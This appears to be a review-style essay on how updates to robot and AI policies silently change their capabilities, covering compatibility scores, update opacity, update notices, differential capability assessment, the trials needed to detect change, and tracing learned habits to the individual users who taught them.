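Developers of language models had noticed the same pattern earlier. *FlipGuard* (2024) added a constraint to training to limit negative flips, cases in which a newly trained model gives a worse answer than the old one did. Work on robot policies followed in 2025 and 2026, much of it in simulation. In *JevVLA* (2026), adapting a policy raised its success at a basketball task from 28% to 70%, while its success at opening a faucet fell from 100% to 84%. An operator who had never seen the robot fail at the faucet would have had no reason to watch it during that task.

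Training on a single new task is especially risky. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) took a policy that had learned from demonstrations of 117 simulated tasks and trained it on one more task. The policy got better at that task but steadily worse at its general skills. It also did badly when the new task varied slightly, for example when the objects were in other positions. An operator who sees such a robot do the new job well may easily assume that it can do the job anywhere on the table.

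Training on broader data reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *VLA-Retain* (2026) compared two ways of training five robot policies to cope with changed conditions. One used data for a single kind of change, such as a moved camera, and the other used data for nearly all the kinds of change in the test. All five policies did better overall with the broader data, but each still got worse under at least one kind of change.

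A later update can also repair what an earlier one broke. *F4R* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its failures in cycles. After the first cycle, its success rate rose from 65% to 100% at putting fruit in a basket but fell from 60% to 50% at placing a cup on a coaster. The average of the two rose from 62.5% to 75%, which would have hidden the drop. The second cycle raised the cup task to 90%. The success rates for each task are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 attempts per task. If so, the drop to 50% was only two extra failures.

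Small drops like this one are hard to interpret, because a robot doesn't always do the same thing twice. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of success at every job. If a developer runs it through the same jobs twice without updating it, it will succeed the second time at about 90% of the jobs it managed the first time. Its compatibility with itself is 0.90, the same as in the example where the operator lost half her earnings. Anyone who applies the compatibility score to robots therefore has to measure the old version's compatibility with itself first, and count only the shortfall below that level as damage from the update.

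*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes tools for measuring this kind of run-to-run variation. It covers robots that keep training after deployment, which can lose the ability to do individual tasks while their average performance still looks good. Its method protected tasks better than the alternatives in simulation, but with the small amount of computing used, no version beat the policy it started from.

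Reports from users are harder to interpret. Mohanty and colleagues describe how, in September 2023, a Tesla with newly updated driving software swerved towards a median at high speed until its driver intervened. Several other drivers reported similar problems. Without a test of the old software on the same roads, we can't tell from these reports whether the update took away something the car could do before.

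### What compatibility costs

A developer who insists on compatibility may have to turn down a more accurate system. The new version in the earlier example is right on 170 jobs in 200 and has a compatibility of 0.90. Suppose the developer could instead release a fully compatible version that is right on 165. An operator who keeps her old habits for the first 200 jobs earns \$3.20 with the more accurate version and \$6.40 with the compatible one. Once she knows each version perfectly, she earns \$6.80 per 200 jobs with the more accurate version and \$6.60 with the compatible one. At a gain of 20 cents per 200 jobs, the more accurate version needs another 3,200 jobs to make up for its lower earnings at the start. It is worth releasing on a busy packing line, but not for a robot that does ten jobs a day or gets another update next month.

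The case for trading performance for compatibility is weaker when the improvement is large, because an update can't break more jobs than the new version fails at. The fleet-trained robots that went from 60.0% to 97.5% at the charger task now fail 5 times in 200, so even if all 5 failures were new, compatibility would still be about 0.96. Giving up much of that improvement to avoid a few new failures would make little sense unless they were dangerous. The compatibility score doesn't distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones, because a dropped towel lowers it as much as a dropped kettle.

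Protecting old skills can also improve performance. *REDIRECT* (2026) presents a method for removing a bad habit from a robot policy with brief extra training. The robot succeeded 39% of the time when the training targeted only the habit, and 86% when it also included examples of behaviour worth keeping. If an update is damaging skills that the robot needs for the same job, preserving them improves its performance and helps keep the operator's expectations accurate.

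Another option is to add new skills without changing the existing ones. *Teach and Grow* (2026) proposes storing each skill as a separate block, so that a developer can add and test one without retraining the whole policy. But a method that only preserves what a robot can already do may not benefit its users. *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface* (2025) tested, on simulated kitchen robots, whether a policy that chooses among a set of skills still worked after updates to those skills. Several of the methods it compared forgot old skills. One kept the existing policy working but never improved it.

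The same can happen with an operator. If an update breaks nothing and she keeps her old habits, she earns the same \$6.40 as before and goes on doing jobs that the robot could do for her. Someone has to tell her what has improved, or she has to find out by trying.

Bansal and colleagues regard compatible updates and teaching users about changes as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves people less to relearn. They doubt that teaching is enough on its own. If updates are frequent, experts won't take a lesson after each one, and a single update may change the system's behaviour in a great many cases. They also think it is often impossible for the developer to summarise the changes in a way that people can understand.

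## Why explaining the current version does not explain the change

Developers have many tools for explaining what a system does. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, while others describe a system's general strengths and weaknesses. If a developer ran any of these again after an update and showed operators the result, it would describe only the new version. Operators who knew the old version might still not know what had changed.

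Suppose the parcel robot's update arrived while the packer was on leave for a month. On her first day back, she sees the robot drop a box with dark tape. She could ask four questions about the drop.

| Question | Possible answer | What someone needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot drop this box? | It misjudged where the edge was and closed its gripper too early. | A record of this attempt |
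| How does the robot behave in general? | It handles plain boxes and shiny bags but drops boxes with dark tape. | Many attempts by the current version |
| What has changed since last month? | It now handles bags, which it used to drop, and drops boxes with dark tape, which it used to handle. | Many attempts by both versions |
| Why did it change? | The developer retrained it on pictures of shiny bags, and it now mistakes dark tape for the edge of a bag. | Both versions, and knowledge of the retraining |

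Hatherley calls the difficulty of answering the fourth question "update opacity". An update is opaque in this sense if experts who inspect the system can't generally say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

Two other kinds of opacity concern a single version. Training opacity means that experts can't say how the training data produced the network's parameters. The order in which the algorithm receives the data can substantially affect them. Inference opacity means that experts can't say why the system gives a particular output for a particular input, because the network has far more parameters than anyone can hold in mind. Hatherley treats update opacity as a special case of inference opacity involving two versions. An engineer might trace today's dropped box to the misjudged edge without learning whether last month's version would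 have made the same mistake.

Taken literally, this definition makes almost every update to a large neural network opaque, even to its developer. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) sets a lower standard. To "say why", users don't need a full causal account, only enough understanding to identify what lies behind the difference, tell other people about it and act on it. The answer to the third question probably gives the packer most of that. The answer to the fourth would also help her guess what will happen to a box with a dark label, and the technician needs it to fix the fault.

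### The argument from learned expectations

Hatherley's argument has three premises:

1. Users decide when to rely on a system by drawing on expectations they have learned from using it.
2. Updates make some of those expectations false.
3. An explanation of the current version contains no comparison with the version on which users formed their expectations.

So users can't tell from an explanation of the current version which expectations to give up. Hatherley adds that users who don't understand how a system has changed may take longer to adjust and make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the players in the Marvin game did adjust without any explanation.

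The first premise holds best for experienced users, and Hatherley says the problem is worst for people who know a system well and are confident in it. Many operators, like the nursing staff who worked with the patrol robot, don't learn a system that well. An operator with little accurate knowledge of a robot has little that an update could make wrong.

The retraining experiments by Bansal and colleagues provide good evidence for the second premise, as do robots that lost skills as they improved. But updates vary a lot in how many expectations they break, and the problem doesn't arise when an update breaks nothing the operator relies on.

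The third premise is true almost by definition, but it matters less if users can manage without a comparison. With a complete and accurate description of the current robot, the packer could forget the old version, but that description would be long. If the robot handles 200 kinds of parcel and the update affected two, she would have to check 200 entries against her memory to find the two that changed.

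She could also put an explanation of the old version beside one of the new. Hatherley says that post-hoc explanations, in which a separate program reconstructs a system's reasoning from its behaviour, can't provide any insight into how the system has changed. That is true of a single explanation, but comparing two can reveal a change. In the rover's case, anyone who reads "collects samples at half charge" next to "collects samples at full charge" can see the difference.

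This works for the rover because its rules are short and exact. Explanations of neural networks are only approximate, and an error in the explanation of either version can look like a change. Suppose each explanation predicts its version's success or failure correctly in 95 of 100 cases, and the update changed the outcome in 4. If the two explanations are wrong about different cases, then in 10 cases comparing them will show a change that didn't happen or hide one that did, which is more than twice the number of real changes.

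Hatherley thinks that, until better methods exist, the best choice for high-stakes decisions may often be a model simple enough for people to read, such as a small decision tree. Some researchers object that simple models are less accurate, but others find that they often do just as well. This option hardly exists yet for most learning robots, because a small decision tree can't, for example, turn camera images into the movements needed to fold a shirt.

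### When the stated reasons change

Wang and Yin's experiments with mushrooms and loans come fairly close to testing whether people can compare two explanations for themselves. In them, an update changed a model's stated reasons but not its advice. Each participant judged 30 cases and never learned whether the advice was right. With its advice, the model showed the two features that had contributed most to it, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills for a poisonous mushroom. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. One group went on seeing the reasons the old model would have given. For a second group about half the reasons changed, and for a third nearly all of them did.

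The researchers ran the experiment once with mushrooms and twice with loans. After they excluded inattentive participants, these runs had 361, 394 and 412 online workers. In the first loan run, the old model's reasons were ones that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month the loan was issued, and the changed reasons were more sensible, such as credit score. The researchers swapped the two sets of reasons in the second loan run.

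The new reasons didn't reliably affect how often people followed the advice. In the mushroom run, they didn't reliably affect ratings of trust or satisfaction either, probably because few people know what makes a mushroom poisonous. In the loan runs, the group whose reasons changed most became more satisfied if the new reasons were more sensible (by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with the group whose reasons stayed the same) and less satisfied if they were less sensible (by 0.39). Trust changed in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.20, but both confidence intervals just include zero.

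The effects on trust were clearer, at about 0.52 in each direction, among participants who had correctly answered three questions about the old model. Only 98, 112 and 120 people did so in the three runs, less than 30% of each, even though the researchers had chosen the first 15 cases to repeat just three patterns. This is another reason to doubt that users generally form accurate expectations quickly.

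Within this better-informed minority, people who noticed a bigger change in the reasons were more likely to think the model had become more accurate. The new model was no more accurate on these cases, because the old one would have given the same advice. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect an update to be an improvement and take a bigger change to mean a bigger improvement. They recommend highlighting which reasons have changed and explaining why, but they didn't test this.

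We can infer little about robots from the result on following advice. A robot's update usually changes what the robot does, and its operator can often see whether the new behaviour works. Participants in the study saw only a change in stated reasons and could earn a bonus of at most 4 cents per answer. Wang and Yin also didn't measure whether people could predict the updated model's advice, so the study doesn't show whether the new explanations improved anyone's understanding. The assumption that newer means better seems more likely to apply to robots, since people already make it about other products. An operator whose robot starts giving different reasons after an update may think it has improved when it hasn't.

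### Whether this holds machines to a double standard

It may seem unfair to demand more explanation from a machine than from human experts, who also change their minds without telling their colleagues why. Medical guidelines change often, and many doctors who follow them don't know the reasons.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble among people too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment in hospitals kept changing for no clear reason, which left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley also gives reasons to worry more about machines. A colleague can answer questions about what has changed. A small update can drastically change a system's outputs, while a person who learns something minor is less likely to change their judgement that much. Users tend to defer to automated advice, and one system can influence millions of decisions.

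A developer could connect a robot to a language model that answers in words, which weakens the point about answering questions. The answers might be reconstructions that don't match what the policy does, but people's accounts of their own reasons aren't always accurate either.

The point about small changes is more convincing, especially for robots. A robot retrained to pick up shiny bags better may start dropping boxes with dark tape, so the packer can't assume that the rest of its work is as good as before. She could safely assume this about a colleague who had improved at the same task. An update to a shared policy also changes every robot in the fleet, while a colleague's new habit affects only the few people who work with them.

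### Explanations that compare two actual cases

Hatherley suggests new tools for answering what Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, calls bi-factual questions. These compare two things that both happened, as in "Why did the robot drop this box today, when it picked up a similar one last month?" Asking "Why did the robot drop this box rather than pick it up?" instead compares something that happened with something that didn't.

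Most existing tools that make comparisons answer the first kind of question. They might show a rejected borrower that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. That doesn't explain why an earlier version of the system approved an identical application.

Like other post-hoc explanations, bi-factual ones would only approximate the difference between two versions. Hatherley warns that they could encourage people to accept bad outputs by sounding convincing when they are wrong, and that they would give busy users more to think about.

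If a robot handles one box differently after an update than it handled another before it, the update may not be the cause, because the two boxes probably lay at different angles under different light. A developer who has kept the old version can run both versions on the same recorded camera images. But this comparison is only reliable for the first movement, because later images depend on how the robot moved.

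Chance is another problem, as it is for the compatibility score. If both versions drop one box in ten at random, the old version will succeed and the new one fail in 9% of paired attempts ($0.9 \times 0.1$) purely by chance, even though nothing has changed. The developer therefore needs to compare success rates over repeated attempts before explaining any single pair. Even a perfect explanation also comes late for the packer, who won't think to ask for one until she sees a dropped box.

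### Update cards and notices

An update card could warn her in advance. Hatherley describes it as a document developers would give users after each update, covering the new performance figures, notable changes in the training data, and changes in the system's biases and error boundary. It could also describe shifts in the system's general tendencies, such as diagnosing a condition more readily than before.

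Hatherley doubts that developers could keep writing cards for a system that changes every other day, and notes that they often neglect existing documentation after updates. Cards also give users more to read. And because a card describes the system's general characteristics, not how its reasoning has changed, Hatherley thinks it may not reduce update opacity at all. This last objection depends on the stricter meaning of "say why". A card that reads "now handles shiny bags, now drops boxes with dark tape" gives the packer what she needs to do her job, even if it doesn't answer the technician's question.

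Ferrario and Hatherley try to reduce the burden by having developers announce only changes that are large enough to matter to users. The developer lists the measurements that define whether the system is working properly, such as its accuracy, and repeats them after every update. If $\mathbf{m}(t_0)$ is the set of results when the system first went into use and $\mathbf{m}(t_i)$ is the set after update $i$, the developer announces the update when

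$$\Delta(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)) > \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two sets of results, for instance by adding up the differences, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that depends on the setting. (Changes serious enough to put the system outside its approved limits require stronger action, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version.)

The rule can detect a change only in what the developer measures. The parcel robot succeeded 90% of the time both before and after its update, so if the developer measures only the overall success rate, $\Delta$ is 0 and the packer is not told of any change. If the developer measures plain boxes, bags and boxes with dark tape separately, the success rates go from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), and $\Delta$ is 2.

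Comparing each update with the original system catches slow change, in which no single update is noticeable. That would suit a fleet whose policy changes every few seconds and can't have a card for each version. But if the developer announces one update and the next one reverses it, the distance from the original system is zero again. The rule then triggers no announcement, although operators have just adjusted to the first update. Measuring from the last version that operators were told about would avoid this.

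An announcement also has to reach people in a form they can use. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that information about an update may never have existed in usable form, may sit in technical documents that users don't see, or may reach them in terms they can't follow.

In one invented example, a hospital system advises doctors on whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After an update, it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A short banner gives the date of the update and warns that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Doctors can tap it for a comparison, and auditors get a fuller record. The hospital also confirms that it has received the warning, so that a later investigation can establish who knew about the change.

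A robot's supervisor could get a similar banner, but a packer at a conveyor belt may have no screen. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test how different kinds of notice affect how people use a system.

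## Finding out what a changed robot can and cannot do

An update card or a banner can report only the changes that someone has detected. The parcel robot's developer knew that the retraining used pictures of shiny bags, but nobody could have predicted from that alone that the robot would start dropping boxes with dark tape. Someone has to examine the robot itself to find such a change.

How much work it takes to find out what a changed robot can and cannot do depends on whether anyone can write down its behaviour as rules. If so, an algorithm can pick the few questions worth asking. If the policy is a large neural network, the developer mostly has to run the robot many times and count how often it succeeds.

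### Comparing old rules with new ones

Nayyar and colleagues use the rover to illustrate a method they call differential assessment. It starts from a readable model of the old version. For each action, the model lists the preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can do it) and the effects (facts that the action makes true or false). The rules for collecting a rock sample change as follows:

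| Version | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The rover is at the rock with its analysis equipment, and its battery is at least half full. | The rover has a sample, its store is full, and its battery drops from half to reserve. |
| New | The same, except that the battery must be full. | The same, except that the battery drops from full to half. |

The assessor has the first row and wants to find the second. To find it, the algorithm splits the model into entries, each covering one fact and either the preconditions or the effects of one action. A precondition entry has one of three values: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. Effect entries likewise have three possible values. The amount of change is the number of entries that differ, which is five for the rover's sampling action.

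The algorithm also needs a little evidence of how the new version behaves. In the experiments, this was one recorded run of ten actions, with the full state of the world before and after each. The algorithm can settle some entries from this record alone. For example, if the rover sampled one rock with its camera on and another with it off, the camera's state isn't a precondition for sampling. Where the record contradicts the old model, the algorithm marks the entries involved as unknown.

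Suppose the record shows that a half-charged rover at a rock recharged before taking a sample. Under the old rules, it could have sampled straight away. If the rover always uses the shortest plan it can find, something must have ruled out the shorter plan, so the algorithm marks every entry for the sampling action as unknown.

The algorithm then settles these entries with queries. A query puts the agent in a chosen state in a simulator, gives it a list of actions, and returns the number it completed and the state it ended in. For each unknown entry, the algorithm writes three candidate models, one for each possible value, and uses a query for which they predict different results. To find out whether the rover needs a full battery to collect a sample, it takes the state in which the rover collected one and changes only the charge, from full to half. The rover completes no actions. Two candidates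 predicted that it would succeed, so the algorithm discards them and keeps the one that requires a full battery. It checks the other unknown entries in the same way, including some that haven't changed, such as the need for analysis equipment. This produces the second row of the table.

Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six standard planning problems, without physical robots. They treated each standard problem as the changed agent and created its "old" version by altering entries at random. For comparison they used the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, an earlier method that queries the agent about every entry and makes no use of an old model. With half the entries changed, the two methods needed these numbers of queries to reach the same accuracy:

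| Problem | Entries in the model | Queries from scratch | Queries with differential assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 |
| Satellite (taking pictures from orbit) | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 |
| Termes (building with blocks) | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 |

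Differential assessment needed less than half as many queries on the smallest problem and about a fifth as many on the largest. It needs even fewer when the robot has changed less, so it is best suited to small, frequent updates.

However, the differential method can miss changes, whereas the earlier method always arrives at a completely correct model if it runs to the end. The differential method correctly settles every entry it marks as unknown, but it does not check for changes that left no sign in the ten recorded actions. When more than half the entries had changed, its models were at least 70% accurate on five of the six problems. An operator reading one of these models would find current rules mixed with outdated ones and couldn't tell which were which. A developer could at least label the entries that no observation or query has confirmed.

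### Why lost capabilities are hard to see

One observation can reveal a new capability. If the rover samples a rock at a quarter charge, the old rule that sampling requires half a charge must be wrong. A lost capability rarely shows up this way, because the rover plans by its current rules. If it now needs more than half a charge, it recharges instead of trying to sample at half charge, so the record contains only successes.

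Nayyar and colleagues detect lost abilities in two ways. One is to use queries, which can make the agent attempt an action and fail. The other is to put the agent in what they call an optimal planning mode, in which it always takes the fewest steps. They define a loss as an increase in the smallest number of steps between two states, so a detour in this mode is evidence of a loss. Without the mode, a detour doesn't establish a loss, because a rover, for example, may have recharged when it didn't need to.

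A robot driven by a neural network usually has no such mode, but it tends to attempt whatever it is told to do. If it can't open a faucet, an operator who asks it to will see it fail. The changes that stay hidden therefore depend on who chooses what the robot attempts. A robot that plans its own route avoids what it can no longer do, so the operator may not notice the loss. She can also miss improvements if she keeps certain jobs for herself.

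### Relaxing the assumptions

Few working robots meet the conditions for differential assessment. The world must be deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. The assessor must see the complete state. The facts that described the old version must also be enough to describe the new one. The assessor also needs a simulator for the queries and an existing, readable model of the old version.

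*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops the first condition by giving each action several possible effects, each with a probability. One test system was a simulated Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, that served food and cleared tables in a café. In the paper's example, picking up an item works 70% of the time, drains the battery 20% of the time and does nothing 10% of the time. The queries are small policies, such as "if there is an item on the table and the hand is empty, pick it up", and the robot ran each one five times. The algorithm first finds which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting. In all five test settings, the learned models came very close to the true behaviour. But the algorithm can't reuse an old model, so it has to start again from nothing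 after an update.

*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that compares every step it takes with its current model and relearns only the parts that turn out wrong, without anyone telling it that something has changed. On one problem about lifts, a rival method that relearned everything used all 100,000 of its allotted simulated steps on actions unrelated to the task.

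A change in probabilities is harder to notice, because no single step contradicts the model. If a gripper used to slip one time in ten and now slips two times in ten, the possible outcomes are the same as before. Karia and colleagues therefore compare how often each outcome has occurred, $O_i$, with how often the model predicts it, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose the gripper slips 20 times in 110 attempts, when the model predicts 11. The sum is $81/11 + 81/99 \approx 8.2$. If nothing had changed, the sum would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the agent discards its old estimate and starts counting again. It runs this check only after more than 100 attempts, so a robot making ten grasps a day would need over ten days of evidence.

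The changes in this study were to the agent's environment, not its policy. To an observer, however, a gripper that slips because of spilled liquid looks much like one that slips because of retraining. The method still requires full observation and a simulator.

Other researchers have addressed the remaining conditions separately. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) recovers preconditions and effects when parts of the record are missing, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) does so when the records leave out many details of the actions and states. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) covers cases where the user's vocabulary is too imprecise to express what the agent can do. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia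 and colleagues, 2025) studies the systems closest to those that now control robots. It builds readable models of black boxes such as foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) and uses a tree search to generate the test tasks.

Each of these four methods describes one version at a time. A developer could run one before and after an update and compare the results, but this carries the same risk of false differences as comparing two explanations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) does present a theoretical framework for working out which parts of an environment have changed when the environment is only partly observable.

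### How many trials it takes

Since most neural policies come without a readable model, developers usually test them by running the old and new versions on the same jobs and counting the successes. The count varies by chance even if the robot hasn't changed. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) makes a related point about changes in an environment. If an agent starts visiting new states when nothing is random and its policy is fixed, that is good evidence that the environment has changed, but if there is randomness, the agent may have reached those states by chance.

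The number of attempts needed is larger than many people would guess. Suppose an update raises the success rate from $p_1 = 0.80$ to $p_2 = 0.85$. The developer wants no more than a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). The standard approximation for the attempts needed per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1275)}{0.0025} \approx 900$$

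The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At two minutes per attempt, 1,800 attempts would take one robot 60 hours. The 96-robot fleet described earlier, which finished 24 attempts a minute, could do them in 75 minutes. A developer with a fleet can therefore find changes that a hospital with one robot is very unlikely to find on its own.

Large changes take far fewer attempts to detect. The same formula gives about 15 attempts per version for the fleet's improvement from 60.0% to 97.5% at the charger task, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers. With 20 attempts per version, which is common in robot papers, a success rate of 90% must fall to just over 50% before a developer has an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

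These figures also cover only one kind of job. To detect a five-point change for each of ten kinds of parcel, the developer would need roughly 900 attempts per version with each kind. Even if nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests gives a false alarm.

Running both versions on the same jobs can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the update breaks 5% of jobs and fixes 10%, which gives the same rise from 80% to 85%. Testing each version once on about 470 jobs is then enough, which takes 940 attempts instead of 1,800. The reduction disappears if success on a given job is mostly luck, because the old version's result then does little to predict the new one's. With physical robots, the reduction is probably partial, because nobody can put a crumpled towel back exactly as it was.

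A developer can also choose the jobs more carefully. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studies which tasks to rerun on software agents when there isn't time for all of them. Its strategies need only information about the tasks, so a developer can apply them before running the agent. Some come from software testing, where a common approach is to pick tests that differ as much as possible. Others select tasks by difficulty. For robots, a varied selection would probably uncover a lost skill sooner than repeats of the most common job, but it would give a poorer estimate of how often the robot succeeds at work.

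Testing only after official updates may not be enough either. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a software agent in use at a company and found that its performance also changed when the developers had recorded no release. Changes in the agent's reviewers had also hidden a real improvement in its scores. The same could happen with robots if different people decide what counts as a neatly folded shirt before and after an update.

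### When the average stays the same

The parcel robot that swapped one kind of failure for another was a made-up example, but *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. It presents 8,000 simulated tests of whether robot policies can finish a task when something changes partway through. Each test has two runs with the same starting state, random seed and initial actions. Only one run then includes a change, such as an object moving or the camera shifting.

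One policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in 72.5% of 1,000 cases with the camera in its original position and in 72.6% after the camera moved. After the move, it failed in 66 cases that it had managed before and succeeded in 67 that it had failed before. The policy learned nothing between the two runs, so the difference came from the camera. But an update could also change which cases a robot can manage while barely changing its overall success rate.

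The policy kept 659 of its 725 successes, which gives it 0.91 on the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed for updates. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, would not flag a change here because it checks only whether losses and gains balance, so the developer has to look at the individual cases. The shared seed and initial actions remove much of the chance variation, but some of the 133 changed outcomes may still have been close calls that any small disturbance could have reversed. The developer would again need repeated runs to identify these. The real losses may also have something in common, such as objects near the edge of the picture, and an operator could learn that more easily than a list of 66 cases.

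Ranking policies by their average drop in success can also be misleading. Across all 8,000 pairs, SmolVLA's success rate fell the least, by 11.0 percentage points, but it had succeeded only 26.1% of the time to begin with, and it lost 56.1% of those successes. MolmoAct2's success rate fell by 13.4 points, but it lost only 20.8% of its successes. Someone who had learned what each policy could do would have found MolmoAct2 much more predictable than SmolVLA.

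The camera tests also suggest that trials should not always begin from a fresh start. Zhang and colleagues ran three policies a third time with the camera moved before the start. In 84 of the 3,000 combinations of policy and case, the robot succeeded when the camera stayed in either position throughout but failed when it moved midway. A before-and-after trial that resets the scene every time would miss such failures.

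Once the developer has a list of changed cases, someone still has to decide which of them are worth an operator's attention.

### Tracing a change to the person who taught it

If several people have been correcting a robot, an operator may want to know which of them taught it a new habit, and may want to undo that person's teaching. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied both problems with two simulated robots. One carried an object through either of two gaps in a wall, and the other was an arm that put an object on a shelf. The users were programs with fixed preferences. Each monitored ten attempts and corrected whatever conflicted with its preferences. The researchers retrained the policy on those corrections before the next user's turn.

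They define a user's influence on a behaviour as the difference that user's presence made:

$$I_v = b(\pi_{\text{deployed}}) - b(\pi_{-v})$$

Here $b$ measures a behaviour, such as the share of trips through the low gap, and $\pi_{-v}$ is the policy the robot would have had if user $v$ had never taken part. If the robot uses the low gap on 70% of trips and would have used it on 40% without Anna, her influence is 30 percentage points. In a simulation, researchers can measure her influence by rerunning the history without her. A real operator can't ask everyone else to repeat weeks of corrections, so the operator has to estimate it from a log.

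The estimates were poor. With six users, Pathak and Krishna replayed the logged training without each user in turn and ranked the users by how much the result changed. The correlation with the true ranking was only 0.25 when users took over control and 0.32 when they nudged the robot's movements, where 1 would be a perfect match. Counting each user's corrections in the relevant direction did about as well (0.24 and 0.25) and required no training. Replay was better at identifying the most influential user, but it was right only 45 to 50% of the time, so an interface that used it to display "Anna taught the robot this" would name the wrong person at least half the time.

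Replay worked much better when one of three users was clearly harmful, placing objects where they made the task fail. In that case, it ranked that user as the most influential in 85 to 95% of runs. Two runs of the same history with different random seeds produce slightly different robots, so the true influences were noisy, and this noise may partly explain the weak correlations.

Whether Pathak and Krishna could remove one user's influence from the robot depended on how users had corrected it. When users took over completely, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order produced a robot as close to $\pi_{-v}$ as training noise allowed. Mixing the remaining corrections together and retraining once, which is what people usually mean by deleting someone's data, didn't work. The resulting robot leaned towards the preferences of whoever came first in each round of corrections,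 and reversing the order of the users changed whose preferences those were. An explanation of a learned habit may therefore need to mention the order of the corrections as well as who made them.

Nudges caused a deeper problem. The recorded action is then a blend of the robot's choice and the user's:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{user}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, 70% of every correction is the robot's own action, which earlier users had already shaped, so deleting Anna's corrections leaves traces of her influence in everyone else's. For nudges of 20 to 60%, none of the methods tested recovered the robot as it would have been if Anna had never corrected it.

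An operator might instead stop the harmful user from teaching and continue with the others. The robot had learned from that user to put objects in the wrong place, but this habit soon faded because everyone else corrected it. The robot's preference for one of the two gaps lasted longer. At first, it used that gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without the user. After eight more rounds in which everyone else preferred the other gap, the difference was still 10 points because training kept reusing the harmful user's corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to 1 point.

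The experiments used small networks and perfectly consistent users, and the effects were often not much larger than the training noise. Tracing a habit in a household robot is likely to be harder, because real people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges. Tracing also requires a log of who corrected what, in which order and with which random seeds. That log includes data from the person who asked to be forgotten, so Pathak and Krishna advise deleting it once the replay is done, along with the policies saved after that person's first session. The developer can then no longer use those records to explain how the robot came to behave as it did.

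## Choosing which changes to show the operator

A developer who compares two versions of a policy usually finds far more differences than an operator could use. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated cars to merge into the next lane. Both cars in a pair had the same goals and trained for the same length of time, yet they chose different actions between 1,843 and 2,910 times in 1,000 drives. A passenger could probably have ignored nearly all of these differences, since both cars merged well and in the same style.

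Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the few differences worth showing. Most of this work was done between 2017 and 2022 with planning programs or small simulated agents, so the methods would need adapting for the large neural policies that now control many robots.

### Clips in which two versions disagree

A developer can show the operator short videos of situations in which the old and new versions of the robot act differently. Earlier software could summarise a single agent by showing the moments when its choice of action mattered most. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that these summaries work badly for comparing two good agents. Both agents may treat the same moments as important and act alike in them, so their videos look the same even if they behave differently elsewhere.

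Amitai and Amir's algorithm looks for the differences directly. It runs one agent, the leader, in a simulator and checks at every step what the other agent would have done. When their choices differ, the algorithm lets the other agent take over for a fixed number of steps and records where it ends up. It then returns to the point of disagreement and follows the leader to the next one. Because the leader determines which situations come up, the algorithm then repeats the process with the roles swapped. Swapping is especially useful after an update, since a new version that avoids a job it can no longer do would never lead the simulation to that job.

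Many disagreements make no difference in the end. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The algorithm therefore scores each disagreement by its outcome. Each agent has its own estimate of how well things will go from any situation. The algorithm rescales these estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' estimates together to get a value $V$. The importance of a disagreement is

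$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

where $s_L$ is the situation the leader has reached after the fixed number of steps and $s_D$ is the one the other agent has reached.

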